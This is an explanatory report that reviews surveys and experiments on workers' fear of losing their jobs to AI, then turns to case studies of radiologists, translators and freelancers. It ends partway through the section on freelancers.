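The survey question is probably better for comparing groups than for measuring the risk. Workers in occupations with above-average exposure on the 2023 ratings put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21%, compared with 16% for workers in less exposed occupations. Fear therefore rises with exposure, but workers in less exposed occupations are still quite afraid.

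### Learning by using AI

Among people who use AI at work, those who use it for more hours a week are more afraid. Perceived risk is 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours a week, after adjusting for broad occupational group, age, education, gender and race. This is a fairly small difference in fear for a large difference in use, since the median user spends only five hours a week with AI.

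Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers judge the danger by watching what AI can do, rather than by seeing colleagues lose their jobs. To explore this, they split AI users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half and compared the tasks each half used AI for.

| Task done with AI | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
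| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

On their account, people who draft reports with AI see it as a help, while people who watch it write programs see it doing the core of their job. This is plausible, but writing is also the core of many jobs. Lawyers and secretaries both often use AI for writing, yet among those who use AI, lawyers put their risk at 11% and secretaries put theirs at 28%. Software developers who use AI put theirs at 26%, close to the 25% for all users. The samples for single occupations are small (69 lawyers and 26 secretaries), but they suggest that the kind of task explains only part of the fear.

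Careless answers could also produce this pattern. Someone who enters a random number between 0 and 100 will usually land in the more fearful half, since most people give low numbers. If that person also picks tasks at random from the list of 35, rare choices such as equipment maintenance will look more common in that half, and writing will look less common. Random answers about hours would also make heavy use seem linked to fear. Hartley and colleagues included attention checks, which should remove many such people but probably not all.

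Even if every respondent answers sincerely, workers may fear AI before they start using it. Those who expect it to threaten their jobs have a reason to practise with it, and an employer that plans to cut staff may push them to use it.

### Whether the fears have come true

Hartley and colleagues also checked whether exposed occupations had fewer job advertisements or more job losses after ChatGPT's release. They predicted each occupation's AI use from its 2023 exposure rating rather than relying on actual use, because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI to save money. An increase of ten percentage points in predicted use corresponds to an increase of about 0.3 on the exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

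In occupations where predicted use was ten points higher, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. The share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 1.1%. Either change could easily be due to chance. The margins of error rule out a relative fall in advertisements of more than about 8% and a rise of more than about 0.37 points in the monthly rate of job loss.

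They conclude from this that workers' fears "are not borne out". That is fair for mass displacement, but the figures are too imprecise to show whether exposed workers are right to be more afraid than others. An extra 0.14 points a month adds up to about 3 more job losses per 100 workers over two years, and an extra 0.37 points adds up to nearly 9. The difference in fear between more and less exposed occupations is 5 in 100, which is within that range.

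The periods don't match either. The advertisements end in February 2025 and the records of job losses in November 2025, while people who answered in March 2026 were thinking about the next two years. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are misreading the technology or correctly predicting losses that have not happened yet.

One result does point to harm. When the researchers replaced the 2023 ratings with Anthropic's observed exposure, job advertisements fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted use, which was unlikely to be chance. They give this result little weight because observed exposure depends on where people already use AI, which may be where firms were cutting costs anyway. That is a good reason for caution, but observed exposure is also closer to what employers are doing with AI, so it would be wrong to ignore the result. A worker who worries only about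 dismissal may overlook the fall in hiring, which seems to explain most of the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations.

### What Claude users say without prompting

In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to discuss their hopes and fears with an AI interviewer. People from 159 countries took part, using 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compared 80,508 participants' answers with the observed exposure of their occupations.

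A fifth of respondents voiced some concern about AI displacing workers. A narrower measure counts only those who said AI was already replacing their own role or probably would soon. That share rose by 1.3 percentage points for every ten-point increase in observed exposure. At that rate, programmers, whose exposure is 75%, would mention the threat about ten points more often than cooks, whose exposure is zero. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned it three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

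The two surveys measure different things, so the threefold difference can't be compared directly with 21% against 16%. Someone who sees a 16% chance of losing her job counts toward Hartley and colleagues' average, but she may never raise the subject in an open conversation. Counting only people who bring it up selects the most worried, and differences between groups are often larger among them. Comparing the top and bottom quarters also leaves out the people in the middle.

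The free-text answers create a more serious problem. Nobody asked these users their occupation or how likely they were to lose their job, so Claude inferred both from what they wrote. It often inferred the occupation from the last task the person had used a chatbot for, so a nurse who programs as a hobby could be classed as a software developer. Errors like this would make the link between fear and exposure look weaker than it is, but others would make it look stronger. A programmer who complains that AI is replacing programmers reveals both an occupation and a fear, while a calmer colleague may mention neither. Claude may also be quicker to interpret a vague remark as concern about job loss when it comes from a programmer.

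According to notes about the study on Fabio Giglietto's website, only about 11% of respondents stated their occupation outright, and Anthropic repeated the analysis on that group as a check. Anthropic says surveys with direct questions should confirm the findings. The sample is also limited to people with personal Claude accounts who chose to take part, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people feel about its product.

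#### Early careers and faster work

People early in their careers were much more likely than senior workers to say that AI threatened their role. Among respondents who specified who gained from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals. Claude could infer career stage for only about half of the respondents. It treated using Claude for homework as one sign of an early career, so the early-career group probably includes students.

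Anthropic also found a U-shaped link between fear and AI's effect on a person's speed. Among people AI had not slowed down, those with the largest speed gains felt most threatened. If a task that took two hours now takes 15 minutes, the employer may need fewer people to do it.

But people AI had slowed down were also more likely to feel threatened. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their own work but expected it to make work harder to find. An illustrator can consider AI useless and still lose commissions to it, because the client decides what is good enough. Exposure ratings may miss this fear because they measure whether AI saves time without lowering quality, and some clients will accept lower quality for a lower price.

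#### Asking users directly

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* surveyed Claude users about how much of their work AI could do. Their estimates rose with both the 2023 ratings and observed exposure, so they seem to have a rough idea of how exposed they are. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, many respondents named judgement and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

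About 10% of respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year. When Anthropic asked why, 38% of them pointed to AI, so only about 4% of all respondents both expected to lose their job and blamed AI for it. This share is not directly comparable with the 20% that Hartley and colleagues found, which is an average probability. If everyone in an office sees a 20% risk, the average is 20% even though nobody thinks they are likely to lose their job.

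### Heavy users and the two fears

Gallup has also found that people who use AI more are more afraid for their own jobs. In most of its surveys, about 3% to 4% of workers say technology is very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Gallup reports that between 2023 and 2026, this share was usually more than twice as high among people who used AI at least a few times a week as among others. This makes it less likely that careless answers explain Hartley and colleagues' result.

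Anthropic's poll of the general public seems to show the opposite. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. But the poll asked about job loss as one of several possible harms, not about people's own jobs. The small group who used AI daily both at work and at home worried less than other Americans about every harm on the list, which Anthropic thinks probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. Someone who likes AI may well use it more, worry less about its effect on society and still notice that it can do much of her job.

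In its June 2026 survey, Anthropic found that people who handed over more whole tasks to Claude expected AI to take on more of their work, yet were more optimistic about their own pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. One possible reason is that many people in these surveys work for themselves. Managers made up 23% of the June respondents, and in the earlier interviews most people Claude classed as managers were entrepreneurs. A business owner keeps the time AI saves, while an employee's company may need fewer staff. Anthropic itself suggests that enthusiasts delegate more and that people who delegate more see more of the benefits.

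### Why people feel safer than everyone else

People can be right to expect AI to destroy jobs and also right to feel safe in their own. Suppose AI will eliminate 10% of jobs and every worker knows which ones. Then every worker will correctly expect fewer jobs, but only 10% will fear for their own.

In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) makes the related point that a gap between the two fears can't prove bias while nobody knows each worker's true risk. He looked instead at how the gap changes as people use AI more, because the possible explanations predict different results. If danger feels real only once a person has seen AI at work, the gap should shrink with use. If people look for reasons to feel safe, heavy users should focus on AI's mistakes, and the gap should grow. If people have a fixed habit of thinking that bad things happen to others, use should make no difference.

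Ford used a Pew survey of workers from December 2022, in which 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally and 40% expected one on themselves. Among those who expected a major general impact, 59% of heavy AI users also expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of light users. Among those who did not expect a general impact, the figure was about 9% for both groups. Ford concludes that using AI makes people more aware of the danger to themselves, and that the gap between what workers expect for others and for themselves will probably close as more people use it.

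The survey is a weak basis for that prediction. Pew asked about "impact", which could be good or bad, but Ford treats the answers as concern. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks when Pew ran the survey, yet 35% of the workers counted as heavy users. Most of those heavy users were presumably thinking of voice assistants, film recommendations and the like. Ford also acknowledges that heavy users may simply have had more exposed jobs, which he could not test without data on their tasks. The gap does not seem to have closed, either. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey three years later, people were less than half as likely to see an effect on their own job as on the job market, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

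#### Optimism about oneself

People do seem to be too optimistic about themselves. In the June 2026 survey, Anthropic asked users how likely they, a peer, a junior colleague and a senior colleague were to lose their jobs within a year. On average, users worried more about others than about themselves. Over a third put a junior colleague's risk above 60%.

The answer about a peer is the most informative, because a typical worker can't be safer than a typical peer, while juniors may really be in more danger. But Claude users may not be typical, and people who know how to use AI may be safer than colleagues who don't. *Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract from August 2026, describes surveys in which music workers and students compare their own risk from AI with their peers' risk. It reports early evidence that respondents see themselves as safer than their peers, though data collection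 is still under way.

People are also more hopeful for themselves than for society when the question isn't about jobs. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% expected one on themselves. The difference could arise because some harms to society never reach a particular person, but it is also consistent with people tending to think they will do better than others.

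#### Knowledge and news

Workers also know things about their own jobs that they can't know about everyone else's. An accountant knows how often worried clients call to hear a familiar voice, but when she thinks about the job market, she has to rely on what she reads. The Philadelphia Fed's results fit this, since answers about people's own jobs varied much more between industries than answers about the job market did.

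News coverage is a likely source of the general fear. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several other large companies that have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025, and builders can read about those layoffs as easily as programmers can. Fear for jobs in general is also spread evenly. In Anthropic's poll of the public, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job loss, and it was the top fear in every state. This would make sense if most people had heard the same stories. But none of these surveys measured what news people followed, so the media's role is a guess.

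The two fears are partly connected. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed American adults and Anthropic's own staff. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of American workers thought so. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. People may partly judge the economy by what they see in their own work, or their view of AI's future may shape both answers.

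Workers' knowledge of their own work and the arithmetic of job losses could explain much of the gap between their fear for their own jobs and their fear for jobs in general. Optimism probably adds to the gap, and the comparison with peers is the best evidence for that. A worker can be right that her job is safer than average and still underestimate her risk of losing it.

### How much of the fear exposure explains

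Workers' fear is weakly linked to their own exposure. Hartley and colleagues found a difference of 5 percentage points between the more and less exposed halves of the workforce, while individual answers ranged from 0 to 100%. If the standard deviation of those answers is about 25 points, which would fit the spread they describe, this split explains about 1% of the variation in fear.

That figure probably understates how well people judge their own position. Exposure ratings describe the average job in an occupation, and two accountants may do very different work. Errors in the ratings also weaken any measured link with fear. A survey that recorded each worker's tasks might find a much stronger link. Workers' own estimates of what AI can do come closer to measuring individual exposure, but fear may also raise those estimates.

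Age seems to matter at least as much as exposure. In Ford's analysis, workers aged 65 and over were 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect AI to have a major impact on them, even when both groups held the same view of its impact on workers generally. Older workers have fewer working years left for AI to disrupt. Black and Hispanic workers were 11 to 15 points more likely than white workers to expect a major impact on themselves, which Ford attributes to their longer experience of disruption in the labour market. Information technology workers were about 16 points more likely than hospitality workers to expect one.

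The link between education and fear has changed in line with exposure. Robots mostly threatened manual work, while language models are better at the work that graduates do. Gallup found that by 2023 college graduates were nearly as worried as other workers that technology would make their jobs obsolete. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey, postgraduate degree holders were the only educational group in which more people saw an effect on their own job than did not.

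Fear also seems to depend on how secure a job already was. Among people who use AI at work, Hartley and colleagues found an average perceived risk of 34% for cashiers and 27% for home health and personal care aides, but only 14% for data scientists. The exact figures are unreliable because the survey included only 23 cashiers, 33 aides and 15 data scientists in this group. Still, the order is the reverse of what one would expect if fear followed exposure to language models. A chatbot can do few of a care aide's tasks, but the aide may have little reason to trust that her employer will keep her.

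## Survey experiments on whether facts change the fear

Workers' fear of automation is only loosely related to their own exposure to it, so some of the fear may come from what they have heard. If so, better information should change their fear. An ordinary poll can't test this, because people who know the research on robots probably also differ from others in education, job security and politics.

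In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group different information and ask everyone the same questions. With enough people, the groups start out nearly alike, so a sizeable difference in their answers probably comes from the information. In an invented example, 520 of 1,000 people who read nothing expected unemployment to rise, compared with 450 of 1,000 who first read a reassuring study. Reading the study lowered the share who expected this by about seven percentage points.

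### A reassuring fact about total employment

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany in early 2019. All had a job or were looking for one. In the control group, which read no research, more than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about a tenth expected it to lower unemployment. About 26% were at least somewhat concerned that automation would make them unemployed within five years. The two fears were only weakly correlated, at 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

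People who had been unemployed before were more afraid for their own jobs, as were Americans whose jobs had come to require less skill. Neither group was clearly more afraid for jobs in general. Personal details, job features and political views together explained 14% of the variation in Germans' fear for their own jobs and 18% in Americans', but only 7% of the variation in fear for jobs in general in each country.

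Arntz and colleagues conclude that job features matter for people's fear about their own jobs but not for their fear about jobs in general. Their figures don't fully support this, because people with more routine tasks were also more pessimistic about unemployment in general. The clearest contrast is that people who did more of their work on computers were more afraid for their own jobs but less afraid for jobs in general, much like the heavy AI users in recent surveys.

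About 1,300 other respondents read a short message before answering. It said that digital technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment" and cited Graetz and Michaels' finding that robots had not reduced total hours of work. General fear was 0.15 standard deviations lower in this group than in the control group.

A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Respondents rated future unemployment from 1 (it will fall substantially) through 3 (no change) to 5 (it will rise substantially). The control group's average was about 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The message therefore lowered the average by about 0.14 points, equivalent to one person in seven choosing an answer one step lower. The average was still about 3.4, on the pessimistic side of the scale.

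People's fear for their own jobs seems to have fallen by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. If the true fall had been 0.15 standard deviations, the survey would have had about a 97% chance of detecting it. The message also made no clear difference to what people expected for their own pay, or to how many of their own tasks they thought machines could do.

The effect also depended on people's prior beliefs. General fear fell among those who had expected technology to reduce the value of human work or leave it unchanged. Changes in personal fear were more common among less pessimistic people. So the message seems to have done little to ease the personal fears of the most pessimistic people, although results for these smaller groups are less reliable.

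A different message, that robots had reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment, changed little. Almost 90% of the control group already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

The reassuring message was accurate but selective. A message based on Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States, which show a net loss of jobs, would have been just as accurate and might have increased general fear. Arntz and colleagues chose Graetz and Michaels's study partly because it covered both countries and had already been peer-reviewed. They surveyed the American participants again four weeks later but could not tell whether the effect had lasted.

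### Whether new jobs answer the worker's question

Workers who believed the message could still reasonably fear for their own jobs. Suppose a clerk thinks there is a 30% chance that software will take her job, and a 50% chance that she would then fail to find another. That gives her a 15% chance of ending up without work. If she learns that new jobs usually make up for those lost, she might lower the second figure to 40%, which reduces the total to 12%. The 30% stays the same, because new jobs elsewhere do not stop software from taking her current one.

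She might lower the second figure by less than that, since other people may get the new jobs, just as they got 70 of them out of 100 in the earlier invoice clerk example.

An exposed worker who hears that new jobs will come still needs to know whether she will get one, how long it will take and what it will pay. None of the experiments described here gave workers information about what had happened to people displaced by machines. Such information might calm a worker who imagines ruin, since Dutch workers at automating firms lost an average of about a month's pay over five years. It might also alarm a worker who assumed she would move straight into a better job.

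### Figures for the worker's own occupation

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, gave workers an estimate of the automation risk in their own occupation. They surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Before seeing the estimate, respondents guessed their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average was 35%, but 18% of respondents said zero and 38% said more than 50%. People who had not finished high school put their risk at 56% on average, compared with 32% for college graduates.

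Half of the respondents then saw no further information. The others saw a percentage for their occupation next to their own estimate. Some were told it came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. In both cases it was the average guess that workers in that occupation had given in a 2020 survey, so it reflected other workers' fears and did not measure the risk itself. The experiment can still show how people respond to a higher or lower number, which was its purpose.

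Workers who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate wanted an average income tax rate about 4 points higher than the control group. They also wanted a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) about twice as large, and rated their chance of joining or staying in a union 9 points higher. Good news mostly had less effect, though very good news reduced support for government spending on retraining and on income support for the poor. Neither kind of news clearly changed workers' own plans to retrain or switch occupation.

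These results differ from the correlations in the same survey. The table shows both in standard deviations, adjusted for age, earnings, occupation and other differences.

| Outcome | Workers whose own estimate was 100 points higher | Workers who saw a figure 100 points above their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Support for higher taxes and benefits | +0.87 | +0.22 |
| Support for retraining programmes and help for the poor | +0.16 (could be zero) | +0.22 |
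| Plans to retrain, switch occupation or join a union | +0.87 | 0.00 |
| Populist attitudes | +0.40 | −0.14 (could be zero) |

Workers who fear automation are much more likely to say they will retrain or change occupation, but showing workers a frightening statistic did not lead them to make such plans. Something else may cause both the fear and the plans, such as working for an employer that is in trouble.

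The two columns are not quite comparable, because a worker who sees a figure 100 points above her own estimate is unlikely to raise her estimate by the full 100. If workers moved a quarter of the way towards the figure, a real 100-point rise in fear would have four times the effect shown in the last column. For taxes and benefits that would be 0.88, almost the same as the correlation. For employment plans the estimate would still be zero, but its margin of error would be four times as large, about 0.7 in either direction. The experiment could therefore have missed a fairly large effect of fear on plans.

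Another experiment did find an effect on training. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, told randomly chosen workers how easily machines could do their occupation's work. On average, workers had underestimated how automatable their jobs were, especially in occupations that are easy to automate. The information made them more concerned about their professional future and more willing to train. Willingness to train rose by five percentage points in highly automatable occupations.

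The results may differ because an estimate of what machines can do gives workers more reason to learn something new than a number presented as opinion does. Workers may also find it easier to say they are willing to train than to predict that they will. Either way, information about a worker's own occupation can change how concerned she is about her future, but here it made her more concerned.

### Layoff stories and forecasts of powerful AI

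Frightening news about other people's jobs seems mainly to make people worry about jobs in general. For *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), Ladreit showed 2,977 Americans a news-style article about a food manufacturer laying off workers. One version gave no cause, while another said machines would replace them. People who read that machines were the cause became more worried about American jobs in general but not about their own occupation.

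This reaction is sensible, since a nurse learns nothing about nursing from the news that machines will replace food packers. Everyone read about layoffs, so the experiment measures only the effect of naming machines as the cause. Naming machines did not increase support for government help, partly because it made respondents more likely to think the firm was justified.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on whether it matters how soon people expect the threat to arrive. Some of the 2,440 American adults in the experiment read no forecast, while others read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment. Earlier dates generally did not increase concern more than later ones,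 and the forecasts did not change support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable. With roughly 600 people in each group, the difference between the dates could also be due to chance. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now, so people might take a two-year forecast more seriously today.

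### The price of a safer occupation

People can say they are worried about automation without giving anything up. In *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?*, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024) made people weigh safety from automation against pay. In autumn 2023 they asked 5,952 Swiss residents to choose careers for an imaginary 40-year-old son or daughter. Each respondent saw seven pairs of careers, which differed in education, seniority, pay and the risk of automation. The risk was a 30%, 45% or 60% chance that technology would completely replace the occupation within ten years.

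Researchers can use such choices to calculate how much pay people would give up for a lower risk. Suppose two careers are alike except that one pays 15,000 francs more a year and has a risk 15 points higher. If respondents split evenly between them, they value avoiding each point of risk at 1,000 francs a year. In the actual survey, people would give up almost 20% of the median salary for a risk 10 points lower. Gschwendt's later slides, *How Scary is Automation Risk?* (2024), give a figure of 17%.

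Either figure is very high. If the child were replaced after five years on average and never worked again, they would lose 20 of the 25 years' pay they would otherwise earn before retiring at 65, or 80%. A ten-percentage-point increase in that risk would therefore reduce their future pay by 8% on average, less than half of what respondents would give up.

Part of the excess may be a premium for avoiding disaster, like the one people pay to insure a house. But respondents may also have been more careful with an imaginary child than with themselves, or more willing to spend imaginary money than real money. Men, younger people, the better educated and those more willing to take risks would pay less for safety.

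### What the fear does to training, politics and health

Much of the evidence that fear leads people to retrain is only correlational. Golin and Rauh cite a study of 16 countries in which Innocenti and Golin found that workers who saw a higher risk of automation were more likely to intend to retrain. These workers may also be more ambitious, more used to changing jobs or better informed, any of which could explain the link.

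Young people seem to change their plans when technology changes. Cattaneo and colleagues cite Di Giacomo and Lerch, who found that more young people enrolled in college in response to industrial robots, and Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, who found that prospective apprentices moved away from occupations that rely on language and other cognitive skills after ChatGPT's release. These are actual choices, but they are not direct evidence about fear, because a school leaver might avoid an occupation only because it has fewer openings.

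The political effects seem to depend on whether information changes people's general fear of automation or their fear for their own jobs. In the experiments by Arntz and colleagues, Ladreit, and Menon and Zhang, the information affected general fear but did not change, on average, what people wanted from government. In Arntz and colleagues' experiment, optimists wanted less government help after the reassuring message, while people with neutral views wanted slightly more. Golin and Rauh's figures for workers' own occupations did change what those workers wanted from government. This suggests that people ask for protection mainly when they feel personally at risk, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

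General fear may still affect how people feel about politics. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that seeing AI as a destroyer of jobs makes people less satisfied with democracy. People who held this view more strongly also took less part in political debate about future technology. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, giving workers a figure 100 points above their own estimate raised the share who did not intend to vote by about 5 percentage points.

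None of these experiments measured health, so they can't show whether fear of automation makes people ill. A correlation between fear and poor health would not show this either, because illness gives people more reason to worry about losing a job and can make it harder to find another.

### Whether people do what they say

People's stated job choices can be a fairly good guide to their real ones. Cattaneo and colleagues cite a study of call-centre work by Mas and Pallais, in which survey preferences closely matched those in a field experiment with real jobs. They also cite Wiswall and Zafar, who found that preferences in a similar survey correlated strongly with people's later education and job choices.

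The five-point rise in willingness to train is probably larger than any rise in actual training, because saying yes in a survey is much easier than retraining, which may take months, cost money and not lead to a job. None of the information experiments followed workers for long enough to see who enrolled in a course or changed occupation.

Arntz and colleagues included one decision about real money. They entered respondents in a lottery for $1,000 (€1,000 in Germany) and asked them to decide in advance how much of any prize to give to charity. The choices included food banks and charities for digital education and for children from poor families. About 77% promised to give something. The reassuring message had no clear effect on how much people gave or which charities they chose.

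## Radiologists, translators, freelancers and programmers

Alarm about a real occupation builds over years, while the technology, customers and economy also change, so its effect is harder to isolate than that of a single message in an experiment. But enough time has passed in radiology, translation, online freelancing and programming to compare the warnings with what happened to jobs, pay and new recruits.

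### Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

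The ten years have now passed, and the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had then. In May 2026 a recruiting site listed 7,469 open posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, according to the economist Gans, who heard Hinton's speech. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

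Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Gans puts the 2025 average at $520,000, 48% above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over that decade, so by his figure pay rose about 9% after inflation.

#### What the software leaves to the doctor

AI has taken over parts of reading scans and writing reports. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. He now runs a company whose software drafts the conclusions section of the report, which he says saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. The software doesn't consult with other doctors, monitor patients or perform the hands-on procedures of interventional radiology.

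The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Knowable Magazine that even a program that is more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a person would not. A radiologist therefore has to check each of its decisions, which uses up some of the time the program saves.

The law matters at least as much. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software read scans alone would lose those fees, however accurate the software was. It is also unclear who would be liable if the software missed a tumour.

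#### More scans

Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the rise to AI tools that have made scans cheaper and faster to produce, which would be an example of the productivity effect.

But demand for scans would have risen even without AI, because older people have at least twice as many as everyone else and the large generation born after the Second World War is now passing 65. Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, also attributes the record number of scans partly to doctors' concern about lawsuits. None of these accounts separates AI's share of the growth from the rest. Insurers pay for most American scans, so a lower price may not attract patients the way cheaper cloth attracted shoppers.

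Radiology is therefore weaker evidence that other jobs are safe than people who cite it tend to assume. Machines took over part of one task, the rules required a doctor to finish it, and the population was ageing. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images. We can't judge that narrower claim by the number of jobs, but the number does show that a forecast about one task can be a poor guide to the future of an occupation.

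Most of the radiologists who have suffered are those with jobs. Chang says they have to read more studies every year while the payment for each one falls, and that many are burnt out. Issue Number One finds that AI needs so much oversight that it has not yet eased their workload.

### Translators

Translators had to compete with AI long before most office workers did. Google first used the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, for translation in 2017. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* observed in 2023 that whether a machine could do a translator's job had stopped being a theoretical question years earlier.

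In *Lost in translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes studied the effect of an even earlier tool, the Google Translate app, which came out in 2010. They compared 695 American local labour markets and found that translators' employment declined where more people adopted the app. This comparison alone could mislead, because an area with many new immigrants may both use the app more and need more translators. They therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects use of the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. This second analysis supported the result.

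They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for foreign language skills in general. Even a sales clerk who isn't a translator, but was hired partly for her Spanish, may have lost an advantage.

National figures show the same turning point. The number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until around 2010, then grew very slowly, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Their pay relative to the average worker's peaked at about the same time. In the past five years their number has fallen markedly. Their share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is below the economy-wide average for the first time.

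These figures cover only employees, but a large share of translators are freelancers. On the main online marketplaces, new translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

#### Paid to correct the machine

The new work in translation is mostly post-editing, in which an agency runs the text through translation software and pays a freelancer to correct the output. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English to Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency had cut its rate from $5 per minute of video for translation to $1.50 for post-editing. A translator who translated six minutes of video an hour would have earned $30 at the old rate. To earn the same from post-editing, she would have to correct 20 minutes an hour.

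Agencies assume that checking is much faster than translating, but careful translators dispute this. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, says he has to examine both texts at once and finds checking two or three times harder than translating. Someone who checks less carefully can earn more per hour, at least until a client notices.

Many experienced translators refuse post-editing work, and less skilled people are replacing them, as the theory of expertise predicts when a machine takes over the hard part of a job. Post-editing may not last either, since the Financial Times reports that more companies are beginning to publish machine translations with no human check.

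#### Steady numbers in China

In *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' rice bowl?"), the journalist 樊 (2026) reports on a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a school of translation in Beijing. Peng cited an industry report that puts the number of people working in translation in China at about 6.87 million, growing by 0.9% a year, which at first seems to contradict the American figures. But machines alone complete nearly 30% of translation tasks, and people post-edit machine output in about another 40%. The industry's revenue fell in 2025, although the statistics leave out technology firms that sell AI translation.

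The number of translators can stay steady while each one gets less work. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes four translators, three of whom now translate only on the side. The going rate for written translation has fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200, and some simple jobs pay 30–40.

AI isn't the only cause. The fourth translator, Anna, runs an agency whose income halved in 2020 because the pandemic stopped in-person meetings. Foreign companies have since cut back in China. Her agency has mostly recovered by specialising in medical interpreting, and charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for work that might have brought in 3,500 a decade ago. Her clients want confidentiality and an interpreter who can handle unexpected turns in a live discussion.

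Newcomers cannot easily follow her career path. Clients now insist on years of experience, which beginners used to gain from cheap, simple jobs. Machines now do many of those jobs, and translators learn little about specialist work from the few that remain.

#### Losses that translators reported themselves

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British association, surveyed writers, translators and illustrators about generative AI. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of the translators had already lost work to it. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* adds that 43% of them said AI had reduced their income and 77% expected it to do so in future.

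People who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. Translators also can't always tell why a client has stopped sending work. But the fall in online projects over the same period suggests that most of them were right.

### Freelancers

Clients use online marketplaces to advertise small jobs, and freelancers from anywhere in the world bid for them. A client who no longer needs a writer can stop posting jobs without ending a contract or dismissing anyone, so changes in demand show up much sooner than in ordinary employment.

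In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) used more than three million postings made on one large marketplace between January 2021 and September 2023. They divided the postings into 116 groups by the skills clients listed, had GPT-4o sort the groups into three categories, and corrected its choices by hand. Work is substitutable if someone without expertise could do it with a language model. It is complementary if the model makes an expert much faster but the client still needs the expert. All other work is classed as unaffected.

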